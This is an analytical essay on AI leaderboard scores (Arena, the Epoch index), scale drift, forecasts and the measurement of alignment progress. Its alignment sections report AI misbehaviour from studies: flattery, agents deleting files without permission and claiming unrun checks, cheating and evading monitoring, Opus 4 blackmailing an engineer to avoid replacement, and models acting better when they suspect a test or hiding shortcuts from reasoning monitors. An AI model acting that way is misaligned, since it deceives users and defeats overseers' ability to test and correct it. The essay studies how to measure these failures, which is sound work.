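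Fixing the scores of two models sets the scale's zero point and unit, but new data can still change other models' scores. If a refit made the underlying gap between the two anchors 10% larger, a model at 170 whose underlying distance from GPT-5 stayed the same would drop to about 168. Epoch AI warns that a model's score can move slightly even when there is no new data for that model. When a reader of *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* asked how Epoch would re-base the scale, its rough plan was to keep the two anchors as it added benchmarks. Epoch now says it may revisit them.

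The main weakness is that there may be too few links. The fit by Ho and colleagues used 179 models and 38 benchmarks but only 1,324 scores, about 19% of the possible combinations. If recent models score nearly 100% on the old benchmarks and old models score nearly 0% on the new ones, only models with middling scores on both can link the two sets of benchmarks. One such model could fix the relative position of the two sets but not the relative size of their units. The fit would still give an answer, but one that depends heavily on its starting assumptions about slopes.

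Difficulty is hardest to estimate for the newest benchmarks, and Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates their difficulty because few models do well on them yet. They excluded models with three or fewer benchmark scores. When they loosened that rule, most estimates stayed similar, but more models came out implausibly strong or weak. The current rule is stricter and requires at least four scores between 10% and 90%. They also re-estimated the rate of improvement 100 times, dropping a random set of benchmarks each time. The median was 0.54 units a year, close to the original 0.55, and 95% of the estimates fell between 0.43 and 0.64. The general trend therefore doesn't depend on any particular benchmark, but its estimated speed depends somewhat on which ones are included.

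According to *Epoch AI*, a page of third-party notes, Anthropic's in-house version of Epoch's public index combines Epoch's public data with hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. Both versions use the same method, but their scores are not directly comparable because few results connect the two sets of data.

Ho and colleagues also ran a rough check for benchmarks that had become easier because developers trained for them. They compared capability estimates from benchmarks that leading developers had used in their publicity with estimates from the rest. Estimates from the first set were 0.12 units higher on average, or about a fifth of a year's progress. Random splits of the benchmarks often produced differences that large, so the result is weak evidence either way. The check covered only 19 benchmarks and would miss a problem that affected both sets equally.

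A single capability score also hides differences in what models are good at. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* partly addresses this by fitting separate scores for fields such as mathematics while keeping the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes from the general fit. A mathematics score of 160 then means a model did as well on those benchmarks as a model with a general score of 160 would. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) estimates four abilities at once, but four of its ten runs reached a different solution from the rest. Adding dimensions fits specialised models better but requires more shared results to estimate them reliably.

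Changes in method can make scores less comparable even on a linked scale. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, describes a switch to a fit with better-justified margins of uncertainty. The new fit can't handle scores of exactly 100%, so Epoch replaces them with 99.9%. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, objects that the index depends on this choice. The index's formula could explain why. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.21, a score of 99.9% taken alone puts a model 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty, while 99% puts it only 22 points above. A model's other scores dilute the effect, but it will be largest for the strongest models, which have the most perfect scores.

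### What a leaderboard should publish

Even with these remedies, a leaderboard should keep a dated copy of every list, with each model's exact version and settings, score, margin of error and vote count. It should also record the prompt mix, anchor and scoring rules used on that date. Without these records, a reader who finds an old score can't know which scale it belongs to.

Arena already publishes a "rank spread" next to each rank, which gives the best and worst positions a model could have based on whether its margin of error overlaps with those of other models. The spread accounts for chance in the votes but not for changes of method, which can shift scores much more. For example, scores rose by about 84 points when Arena dropped Mixtral as its anchor, while the margins of error on well-tested models were about 4 points.

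After each change, the operator should recompute the old lists with the new method, using only the votes available on each original date. A 2024 list recomputed with today's votes would include evidence that nobody had in 2024, which helps estimate a model's strength but not how much the new method changed the scores. Both versions should stay online, since people will keep quoting the original scores. LMArena released its ranking code and promised to release data more regularly, so outsiders could do some of this work if the data included the date and category of every vote.

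The operator should also publish the size of each break, which it can measure by running the old and new methods on the same votes. Most of the sampling error cancels out in this comparison, so a break of a few points can be visible even when each score has a margin of error of 10 points. If all scores move by nearly the same amount, one number is enough. If the gaps between scores are stretched, a formula like FIDE's can describe the change. But if a new rule raises ten models by 20 points and an eleventh by 60, readers need a figure for each model, because subtracting 20 points from every score would leave the eleventh 40 points too high.

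## What the ratings say about the pace of AI progress

Vicuna-13B led Arena's first list in May 2023 with 1169 points, and Gemini 4 Carbon led the list of 22 November 2026 with 1527, but the two ratings are on different scales. On a single scale, the 358-point difference would mean that voters prefer Gemini's answer to Vicuna's 89% of the time. Chiang and colleagues calculated Vicuna's rating from 4,700 votes with Elo updates, which kept the average of nine models near 1000. Arena has since changed its method, anchor and scoring rules.

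A list that includes both models gives a better estimate of the gap. In February 2026 Vicuna-13B had 1141 points on Cherry AI's copy of Arena's list, and the oldest models have hardly changed places since. The gap is therefore about 386 points, which corresponds to an expected win rate of 90% for the higher-rated model.

The naive subtraction is only 28 points off because two changes in Vicuna's score happened to partly cancel out. The average score of the nine models on the first list rose from 999 to 1022 by February 2026, which raised Vicuna's score by 23 points. The gap between the best and worst of them shrank from 311 points to 188, which lowered Vicuna's score by 51. Both changes raised the score of StableLM, which came last, taking it from 858 to 953.

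Even the corrected gap overstates progress among leading models. The first list had only open models, although OpenAI had released GPT-4 about seven weeks earlier. GPT-4's March version has 1287 points on the February 2026 list, so 146 of the 386 points separate Vicuna from a model that already existed when the first list came out. Gemini 4 Carbon leads that version of GPT-4 by 240 points, which implies an expected win rate of 80%. Voters have probably never compared the two directly, so the 80% depends on a long chain of comparisons involving other models.

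### Arena and the Epoch index since February 2026

The table compares Arena scores with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results on benchmarks with known answers. The Arena scores come from the February 2026 list, except Claude Fable 5.2's, which comes from IT之家's copy of the November list. The index values come from data that Epoch AI collected on 1 September, except Fable 5.2's, which Epoch published in its 11 November newsletter.

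| Model | Released | Arena score | Epoch index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March version) | March 2023 | 1287 | 126 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 1346 | 129 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 1402 | 143 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 1444 | 138 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 1486 | 153 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 1505 | 155 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 1503 | 174 |

The rise in scores on both scales sped up at first. The top Arena score rose by about 51 points a year from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, and by about 92 a year from GPT-4o to Opus 4.6. Epoch AI finds that its index rose by 6 points a year for ordinary models, and by 14 a year once reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, arrived in September 2024.

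After February 2026 the two scales diverged. Arena's top score rose from 1505 to 1527, a rate of about 30 points a year. The best index score rose 18 points in nine months, from 156, for OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, to 174. The earlier trend would have given a rise of about 11 points. Epoch projected a score of 168 for mid-November, with a 90% range of 164 to 174.

Epoch sometimes refits its index, but refitting explains little of the rise. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.6* page now lists the model at 156 and the best model at 173, a 17-point gap within the same fit. Opus 4.6 ranked 2nd of 155 models on the index when it came out and now ranks 37th of 240. It entered Arena in first place and is still in the top ten there.

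Fable 5.2 leads Opus 4.6 by 17 points on the index, but the two are level on Arena. Between Vicuna-13B, which has 94 on the index, and GPT-4, each index point corresponded to about 4.5 Arena points. Between GPT-4 and Opus 4.6, it corresponded to about 7.6. At those rates, Fable 5.2 should lead Opus 4.6 by 77 to 129 Arena points and win 61% to 68% of votes between them. Fable 5.2 has only 5,216 votes, but its margin of error of ±9 points is much too small to explain the difference.

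### Why the text scores flattened

Of the possible explanations for the tie between Fable 5.2 and Opus 4.6, drift in the scale is the easiest to test. A downward shift would have lowered Opus 4.6's score, which has barely changed, and it would have affected both models equally because they are on the same list. Compressing the scale would have shrunk a real lead for Fable 5.2 but could not have turned it into a tie. The votes that Arena began adding in May came from longer and harder prompts, which should have helped Fable 5.2, the newer model.

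A better explanation is that ordinary chat prompts no longer separate the strongest models. The 30th model on the text list was 76 points behind the first in February and 45 behind in November, although near-copies of the same models fill some of the top 30 places in the November list. The gaps are much wider on Arena's front-end list, where people compare web pages and apps that the models built. The table again uses IT之家's copy of the November lists.

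| Model | Text list | Front-end list |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1527 | 1769 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1506 | 1819 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1503 | 1824 |
| Kimi K3 | 1488 | 1659 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 1484 | 1670 |

Only the rating gaps between models on the same list can be compared across lists. Fable 5.2 should beat Kimi K3 in 52% of text comparisons but in 72% of front-end ones. Some models have different reasoning settings on the two lists, which may account for a small part of this difference.

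Longer tasks separate models that are level on both lists. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 are within 5 points of each other on text and on front-end work, but on Arena's Agent leaderboard, which reports a percentage instead of a rating, Fable 5.2 has 27% and Opus 5.5 has 19%. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, reaches a similar view from using the models. He expects no appreciable difference for most everyday purposes and recommends Fable 5.2 for difficult, complex or long tasks.

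The same thing was visible in February. Artificial Analysis' *Opus 4.6 Takes Lead in Agentic Real-World Knowledge Tasks* (2026) put Opus 4.6 nearly 150 points ahead of GPT-5.2 in a pairwise rating based on 220 work tasks, which implies a win rate of about 70%. On Arena's text list the gap was 69 points, which implies about 60%. But the two models were less than 2 points apart on the Epoch index, so it too can miss differences that matter for some kinds of work.

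Voters may also be unable to judge harder answers. The front-end list doesn't settle this, because anyone can see whether a web page works, while checking a proof or a tax calculation takes expertise. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, so informed judges can still find plenty wrong with the best models. But these tasks differed from the ones people bring to Arena. A direct test would have specialists judge the same pairs of answers as ordinary voters.

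Finally, progress in what voters value may really have slowed. Companies have apparently made large improvements in reasoning and coding that do little for an ordinary chat. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, for example, came out ten months after GPT-4.5 and scores about 16 points higher on the Epoch index, but on the February 2026 list it had 1436 points at its high reasoning setting, 8 fewer than GPT-4.5. No OpenAI model was in the top ten of the text list in November, although GPT-6.2 Astra is one of the two leaders on the index.

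The flattening is probably due mainly to the prompts, since the same models differ more on other tasks. It is harder to say whether answers to everyday prompts have little room left to improve or whether voters miss the improvements. Either way, 22 points in nine months is a poor estimate of how fast AI in general has been improving.

### A forecast built on Arena scores

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, used Arena scores to predict how well future models would do on agent benchmarks. Their method has two steps:

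Arena score = c × release date + d

benchmark score = 1 / (1 + e^−(a × Arena score + b))

They fitted the line relating release date to Arena score to models that had set a new record when they came out, and the curve relating Arena score to benchmark score to all the models they had tested. Together, the line and the curve predict a model's benchmark score from its release date.

The researchers tested the method by fitting it to older models and predicting the scores of newer ones, using 38 models and six benchmarks. The typical error for record-setting models was 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 when they predicted benchmark scores directly from the date. Replacing the Arena score with a summary of results on other benchmarks reduced the error slightly, to 8.2 points, but they chose Arena scores because almost every leading model has one. Some of the test periods were only two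 months long, so these errors are weak evidence of how accurate forecasts a year ahead would be.

The paper, published in February 2025, predicted that models with the best available tools and prompts would score 87% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to fix, in January 2026. The actual figure was about 80%. Claude Opus 4.5 was the first model to exceed that level, in November 2025, according to aiblogx, and DropThe (2026) lists Opus 4.6 at 80.8% in February 2026. The forecast was 6 or 7 points too high, although the paper had warned that it might be too conservative. An error of that size is within the range the backtests suggest.

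A second forecast, of 54%, was for the researchers' own simple setup with a limit of 50 messages, so published scores don't test it directly. Arena scores are also a poor guide to small differences on this benchmark. gu-log's *SWE-bench February Exam Results Are In* (2026) reports a test, run through a plain command line, in which Opus 4.5 beat Opus 4.6, although the newer model was more than 30 points ahead on Arena.

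Progress was closer to the forecast of Arena scores than it first appears, because Arena's scale had shifted. A straight line through the record-setters in the paper's agent data rises by about 77 points a year and reaches roughly 1400 in January 2026. Gemini 3 Pro, the best model that month, has 1486 on the February list, about 86 points above the line. But the fourteen models with scores in both the agent data and the February list gained 64 points on average. Without that shift, Gemini 3 Pro would have about 1422, only 22 points above the line.

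Forecasters who ignore the shift can make a large error. Pimpale and colleagues give o1 an Arena score of 1335, while the February 2026 list gives it 1402. With the newer score, their old curve would predict that o1 fixes about 54% of the bugs on SWE-bench Verified, but it fixed 34% in their test. They anticipated this problem and advised reading a forecast Arena score as a position relative to the models of early 2025.

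Correcting for the shift would not have fixed the method after February 2026. Arena scores have risen only slightly since then, so anyone who used them to predict progress on agent tasks would have expected very little.

### Bets on first place

The prediction market Polymarket has used Arena to settle bets on which company has the best model. Under the rules for August 2025, which Accrue's *Which company has best AI model end of August?* reproduces, the winner was the company with the highest text score at noon on August 31, with style control off. Ties went to the company that came first alphabetically. The contract on Google alone drew $2 million in trades from 3,554 traders, according to Polymarket Explorer.

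Style control can change which company ranks first, so a prediction market's rules have to specify which ranking counts. In September 2025, Polymarket ran a market that used the ranking with style control on (Accrue, *Which company has top AI model end of September?*). If another market used the ranking with style control off, the same votes could make one company the "best" and another the "top" on the same day.

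A bet on which model ranks first doesn't need a stable rating scale, but small differences in rating can decide it. On 22 November, Gemini 4 Carbon led Gemini 4 Argon by 7 points, and Carbon's own score had a margin of ±10. Google makes both models, so if they had swapped places, the winning company would have been the same, but a bet on single models, such as the one in Accrue's *Best AI model on April 17?*, would have had a different winner.

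A bet on a particular score is much more exposed to drift. Polymarket Explorer's *Will any AI model reach ___ Overall Arena Score by December 31?* describes a market on the scores models will reach in 2026 with style control off. In May, traders saw a 32% chance that a model would reach 1550 and an 18% chance that one would reach 1600, according to a copy of Polymarket's own page for the market. Those odds combine a forecast about models with a forecast about Arena's rules. If Arena went back to fixing Mixtral's score at 1114, scores would drop by about 84 points, and a model that had just passed 1600 would be at about 1516.

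Other markets are based on benchmarks that don't use votes. Kalshi, another prediction exchange, has a contract on which company will lead the coding ranking of LiveBench, a benchmark with regularly rewritten questions, on 31 December 2026. 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 led in August with 85.99, about two points ahead of OpenAI's best model. Traders gave Anthropic nearly a 60% chance of winning, while a panel of eight experts gave it 35% and OpenAI 37%. The traders and experts disagreed about what the companies would release by December, which has little to do with how LiveBench or Arena calculates scores.

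### What a ranking can still answer

Arena's defenders can reasonably say that a leaderboard is meant to help people choose among current models. IT之家 similarly cautions readers of its weekly lists that the scores reflect users' preferences, not absolute ability. The tie between Opus 4.6 and Fable 5.2 is useful to someone choosing a model. Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, compared with $5 and $25 for Opus 4.6, so someone who mostly wants help with everyday questions can save money by using Opus 4.6, the older model. Gemini 4 Carbon ranks higher than both and costs less, at $2 and $10.

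The defence doesn't cover using the top score to measure progress. Forecasters can still use a ranking to settle questions about order, such as which company will lead on a given date, whether a new model will overtake a particular rival, or how long a leader will stay in front.

Ratings can also show how far one group of companies trails another. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 1488 points on Arena. Gemini 3 Pro, released the previous November, had reached 1486 on nearly the same scale, so Moonshot was about eight months behind. On the Epoch index, Kimi K3 has 157, a level that OpenAI first passed in March 2026 with GPT-5.4 Pro, so the lag there was about four months. Moonshot seems to be closer to the leaders on benchmarks than in ordinary chat.

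## What the ratings say about progress in alignment

An aligned model does what its users want without deceiving them or harming other people. Rising Arena scores may partly reflect progress in alignment, since people tend to vote for answers that do what they asked, but voters also reward qualities that have little to do with alignment and some that work against it. Even a score that measures safe behaviour may not be comparable between generations of models.

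### What voters reward

People tend to prefer answers that agree with them. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues analysed about 15,000 human choices between two answers and found that agreement with the user's stated views was one of the best predictors of which answer people chose. Arena's voters also favour answers with a very positive tone. Surge AI, which sells human-rated training data, lists flattery among the fastest ways to climb the leaderboard, along with padding, formatting and emoji. Surge has a commercial interest in criticising Arena, but the research broadly supports this claim.

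OpenAI saw the same effect after it updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users so readily that OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but users in a small trial seemed to like it, and OpenAI had no specific test for flattery before release. Arena's voters might well have liked the update too, because they also judge answers by their immediate impression.

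Voters also can't easily check facts. For its factuality ranking, Arena had search agents check over 2 million claims from models' answers. A model's accuracy had only a weak positive correlation with its preference score. Nearly every company's preference scores had risen over time, but only OpenAI's flagship models had also become steadily more accurate. Google's most accurate models were still the Gemini 2.5 series from 2025, although Gemini 3 Pro led Gemini 2.5 Pro by 37 points on the February 2026 list. Accuracy is an imperfect measure of honesty, since an honest model can be wrong and a model that refuses to answer makes no false claims. But the result shows that a company's models can become more popular with voters without becoming more accurate.

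Harm to other people barely affects the scores. Someone who asks for a scam letter will presumably vote for the model that writes it. For a safety leaderboard published in December 2026, Arena went through 180,000 real conversations and picked out 735 requests (about 0.4%) that a model should refuse. There may have been more, but if the share was 0.4%, a model that went from winning all such votes to losing all of them would drop by only about 3 points.

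### The case for counting user preference

Following a user's wishes is still a large part of alignment. An assistant that ignores instructions or lectures people is badly aligned with them, even if it does no harm. Arena argues more narrowly that it is right to reward style, because a chat assistant has to communicate well. A model could get a perfect score on a test that counted only refusals by refusing everything, so the index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) also checks whether models answer harmless requests.

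Researchers treated helpfulness and harmlessness as separate goals before Arena existed. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) rated Anthropic's early assistants on a separate Elo scale for each. They also trained models to predict which answer people would choose. A model trained only on choices about helpfulness did worse than chance at predicting choices about harmlessness, and vice versa. On a single combined scale, a gain in helpfulness could have hidden a loss in harmlessness.

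An Arena score is therefore evidence about one part of alignment, namely how well an answer serves the user as far as the user can tell.

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) found that scores on many safety benchmarks closely follow general capability. For example, a more knowledgeable model makes fewer false statements even if it is no more honest. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) tested 24 models in 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviours and found that one general factor explained much of the variation between models. This makes a single alignment score more defensible. But the factor comes from differences between models, so it can't show an improvement that all of them share.

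### Why relative safety ratings can't give a level

Suppose a judge reads two models' answers to the same risky request and prefers the safe one. If both answers are safe or both are harmful, the result is a tie. Let model A do harm on a share a of requests and model B on a share b, independently of each other. With ties left out, A's odds of winning are

[b / (1 − b)] ÷ [a / (1 − a)]

If model A does harm on 1% of requests and model B on 3%, A wins 75.4% of the decisive comparisons and leads by 194 points. If both rates halve, to 0.5% and 1.5%, A wins 75.2% and leads by 193 points, so the lead hardly changes even though each model does harm half as often.

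The same win rate can also describe very different levels of safety.

| A's rate of harm | B's rate of harm | A's win rate without ties | A's score with ties as half a win |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 67% | 75% | 63% |
| 10% | 25% | 75% | 58% |
| 1% | 2.9% | 75% | 51% |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 75% | 50.1% |

In the top row, A helps with four dangerous requests in ten and still beats B 75% of the time.

Counting a tie as half a win gives model A a score of ½ + (b − a)/2, where a and b are the rates at which A and B do harm. This gives a little more information, but it can mislead in another way. If A does harm on 10% of requests and B on 30%, A scores 60% and leads by 70 rating points. If both rates halve, A scores 55% and its lead falls to 35 points, even though A now does harm half as often.

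Measuring one model's harm rate directly would let someone calculate the other's from their comparisons. If A does harm on 10% of requests and wins 75% of decisive comparisons, B's rate must be 25%. But anyone who can measure A's rate can usually measure B's too, which makes the comparison unnecessary.

For its December 2026 safety leaderboard, Arena tested 15 models with public weights directly. It ran each model on the 735 requests five times, in a sandbox without internet access, and other models judged whether the tested model had helped. The models complied in about 15% of runs on average, with rates ranging from 3.6% for Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small to 44.2% for MiniMax's M3.1 Flash.

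Even an absolute rate depends on how the tester counts. On average, the models complied at least once in five tries with 28.8% of requests, and M3.1 Flash did so with 68.3%. If each try had an independent 15% chance of compliance, the figure would be 56%, so the models must comply repeatedly with some requests and hardly ever with others. Also, 29.5% of the time, a model took some action before refusing. A tester who counted those cases as failures would get a higher rate from the same runs.

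### Arena's Alignment Index

Arena's Alignment Index, launched on 8 October 2026, compares 27 models across 90,000 sessions in which people gave agents real work. Arena says the index's signals include unauthorized actions, false attribution and deceptive completion. For example, agents deleted files without permission and claimed to have run checks they never ran. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 were among the highest-scoring models, and Arena concluded that alignment was improving across generations.

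The index uses the same kind of sessions as Arena's Agent leaderboard, whose original method Arena described in June. Arena assigns a model to each session at random and records an outcome for each signal, using user feedback, error messages and automatic analysis of the conversation. A model's score on a signal is its average outcome minus the average for an equal mix of all the models. Arena averages each model's scores across signals.

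Random assignment is a strength because models tested in the same weeks get similar users and tasks. If the Alignment Index also assigns models at random, newer models that beat older ones in the same period probably behave better.

Comparing scores from different dates is riskier. Suppose three models succeed in 60%, 70% and 80% of sessions, so their scores are −10, 0 and +10. If all three improve by 10 percentage points, the scores stay the same. If a fourth model that succeeds in 90% of sessions joins instead, the first three drop to −15, −5 and +5 even though their success rates haven't changed. Arena also gives recent sessions more weight, so scores can move as people's tasks change.

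Longer tasks can make agents look worse aligned. Suppose one in every 1,000 of an agent's tool calls, such as running a command or writing a file, is unauthorized. Agent Arena sessions averaged about 16.5 calls in June, and at that length 1.6% of sessions would include at least one unauthorized call. At 50 calls a session, 4.9% would. The rate also depends on users, because a deletion is unauthorized only if the user hasn't allowed it. If users give agents broader permission, the rate will fall even if the agents delete just as many files.

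*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) shows how much measured rates of misalignment can depend on the source of the coding sessions. Zhang's team at Transluce, a research organisation, had a language model judge 8,600 real sessions from a public dataset and from Transluce's own use. Agents seriously oversold their success in 1.8% of sessions from one source and 0.1% from the other. The rates for evading monitoring were 1.9% and 0.0%. If the first source grew from 20% to 80% of all sessions, the overall rate of overselling would rise from 0.44% to 1.46%, even with the same agents and the same judge.

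Agent Arena's Steerability signal also shows how a new definition can change the scores. Until 30 September, it was the share of user-corrected mistakes that a model fixed. Suppose one model makes 30 mistakes in 100 turns and fixes 24, while another makes 5 and fixes 3. The old score would be 80% for the first and 60% for the second, although the second is plainly easier to work with. The new version counts every turn that Arena can judge.

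On 12 October, Arena replaced Bash Recovery, which measured how quickly an agent recovered from a failed command, with Bash Reliability, which measures failures per command. It also replaced its rules for detecting failures with a language model that reads each command's purpose and outcome, because the rules had flagged some correct tests and empty searches as failures and missed some errors inside longer commands. Many models' scores shifted. Both changes look like improvements, but a score saved in August measures something different from one saved in November. Arena updated the method again on 18 November.

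The Alignment Index is exposed to the same problem, since judging whether an agent deceived someone is harder than judging whether a command failed. False alarms distort the reported rate more when the behaviour is rare. Suppose one model deceives users in 2% of sessions and its successor in 1%. A judge that catches 60% of cases and wrongly flags 1% of clean sessions would report 2.2% and 1.6%, so a halving would look like a fall of about a quarter. A better judge that catches 90% and wrongly flags 0.2% would report 2.0% and 1.1%. Switching to the better judge would also cut the successor's reported rate from 1.6% to 1.1%, even though the model hadn't changed.

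### Tests in developers' system cards

When most leading developers release a model, they publish a system card, a report on its tests and safeguards. Anthropic's cards include automated behavioural audits, in which one model plays the user and sets up situations that might lead the tested model to misbehave, and another model scores the conversations. For Claude Sonnet 4.5's card in September 2025, Anthropic also ran the audit on earlier Claude models, so readers could compare generations under the same conditions.

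Some other results allow a direct comparison. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) gives rates of flattery and deception for GPT-5 and earlier models on the same tests. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* compares models independently of their developers, by testing new releases on private questions. One of its tests measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives that rate for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

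| Behaviour | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery, in OpenAI's targeted test | GPT-4o: 14.5% | GPT-5: under 6% |
| Deception, in conversations typical of ChatGPT | o3: 4.8% | GPT-5 with reasoning: 2.1% |
| Cheating, in Gray Swan's test | Gemini 3.8 Flash: 62.8% | Gemini 4 Neon: 8.0% |

These results are much better evidence of progress than a rise in Arena scores, but each has weaknesses. OpenAI chose its own tests, and it had good reason to train against flattery after the GPT-4o episode. Gray Swan's figure is an average over 25 scenarios, so one scenario in which an agent always cheats adds 4 percentage points. One or two scenarios can't explain a drop from 62.8% to 8.0%, but the two Gemini models may belong to different product lines.

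A relative improvement is less informative because it omits the underlying rates. In the system card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 (2025), Anthropic reported that Opus 4 wrote code to fit specific tests, instead of solving the general problem, 67% less often than Claude Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic tested both models, so the comparison is sound. But a 67% reduction could mean a fall from 60% to 20% or from 3% to 1%.

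In a fictional scenario described in the same card, Opus 4 learned that an engineer was about to replace it and that he was having an affair. It tried to blackmail him in 84% of runs. Anthropic wrote that earlier models did so less often but gave no rates for them, so the card provides no baseline for comparison. A month later, *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright and colleagues, 2025) reported a rate of 96% for the same model in a different version of the scenario. Reading the two figures as a trend would wrongly suggest that the model had become worse.

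Audit results are also hard to compare over time because the auditor improves too, so measuring progress requires running the new auditor on the old model. Suppose last year's auditor got model A to deceive it in 4% of conversations, and this year's stronger auditor gets the same 4% from model B. If the new auditor gets 6% from A, B is a third less deceptive than A when both face the same auditor.

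Outside testers can apply the same method to several generations of models. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK's AI Security Institute describes tests it ran on Claude Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Opus 4.5. Each model worked as a research assistant in a simulated AI company, where it had opportunities to sabotage its work. Outside testers can also examine developers' own tests. OpenAI has agreed to let Transluce staff review its internal alignment tests for six weeks, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Such reviews matter because a test can be stable over time and still miss most deception.

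### Models that recognise tests and hide shortcuts

A lower rate of misbehaviour can also mean that a model has become better at recognising tests. In its system card for Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic reported that the model said it suspected it was being tested in about 13% of conversations in the automated audit. When researchers suppressed the internal activity linked to this suspicion, the model misbehaved somewhat more often in some tests.

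Lynch and colleagues found a much larger difference in the blackmail scenario after asking Opus 4 to consider whether it was being tested. It attempted blackmail in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was a test. The two groups of runs may have differed in other ways, and a model's stated belief isn't proof of what drives its behaviour. But if both rates hold, the overall score depends heavily on how often the model recognises the test. If recognition rose from 20% to 80% of runs, the overall blackmail rate would fall from 45% to 16%, with no change in how the model acts when it believes the situation is real.

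Running the old and new models through the same test doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, because the new model may realise that a scenario is a test when the old one didn't. Testers need to report how often each model seems to recognise the test, and to use situations close to real work. Sessions like Arena's have an advantage because they are real, though their tasks and users change over time.

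A model could also learn to stop mentioning shortcuts that it still takes. Suppose a developer penalises a model whenever it mentions a shortcut in its written reasoning. Before this training, the model takes 100 shortcuts in a set of tasks and mentions 90 of them. Afterwards, it takes 85 and mentions 35. A monitor that counts only the shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning would show a 61% improvement, although the model takes only 15% fewer shortcuts.

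CyberScoop reports that when the AI Security Institute tested three GPT-5 versions and two Claude models on hacking exercises, the models often cheated without discussing it in their reasoning and did not reliably admit it when asked. Testers therefore need to check what a model did, for instance which files it changed, as well as what it wrote.

### The minimum for a claim of progress

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) states, "We cannot claim progress in alignment without being able to measure it." OpenAI uses fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial audits. Fixed test results are the easiest to compare across model generations. Monitoring results depend on what people were using the models for at the time, and audit results depend on the auditor's skill. Both methods can find problems that a fixed test would miss, but their results need more correction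 before anyone can read them as a trend.

Anyone claiming that alignment has improved should at least report absolute rates for a defined behaviour, such as "deceived the user in 2% of sessions", and the number of sessions. The old and new models have to take the same test, with the same tools and number of attempts, and the same judge has to score both. A new judge can re-score the old model's saved conversations, but a new test or a stronger auditor requires running the old model again.

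Tests also need enough sessions to detect changes in rare failures. With a perfect judge, it takes about 2,300 sessions per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 2% to 1%. Arena's index averages about 3,300 sessions per model, which is enough to detect that change. Detecting a fall from 0.2% to 0.1% with the same reliability takes about 23,500, and the most serious failures may well be rarer still.

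Gray Swan's cheating test comes closest to meeting these conditions across companies, since it gives absolute rates and uses the same private scenarios for each model. But it covers only 20 models, while the tracker has reports on 78, so most of those releases have no earlier or later cheating rate to compare.
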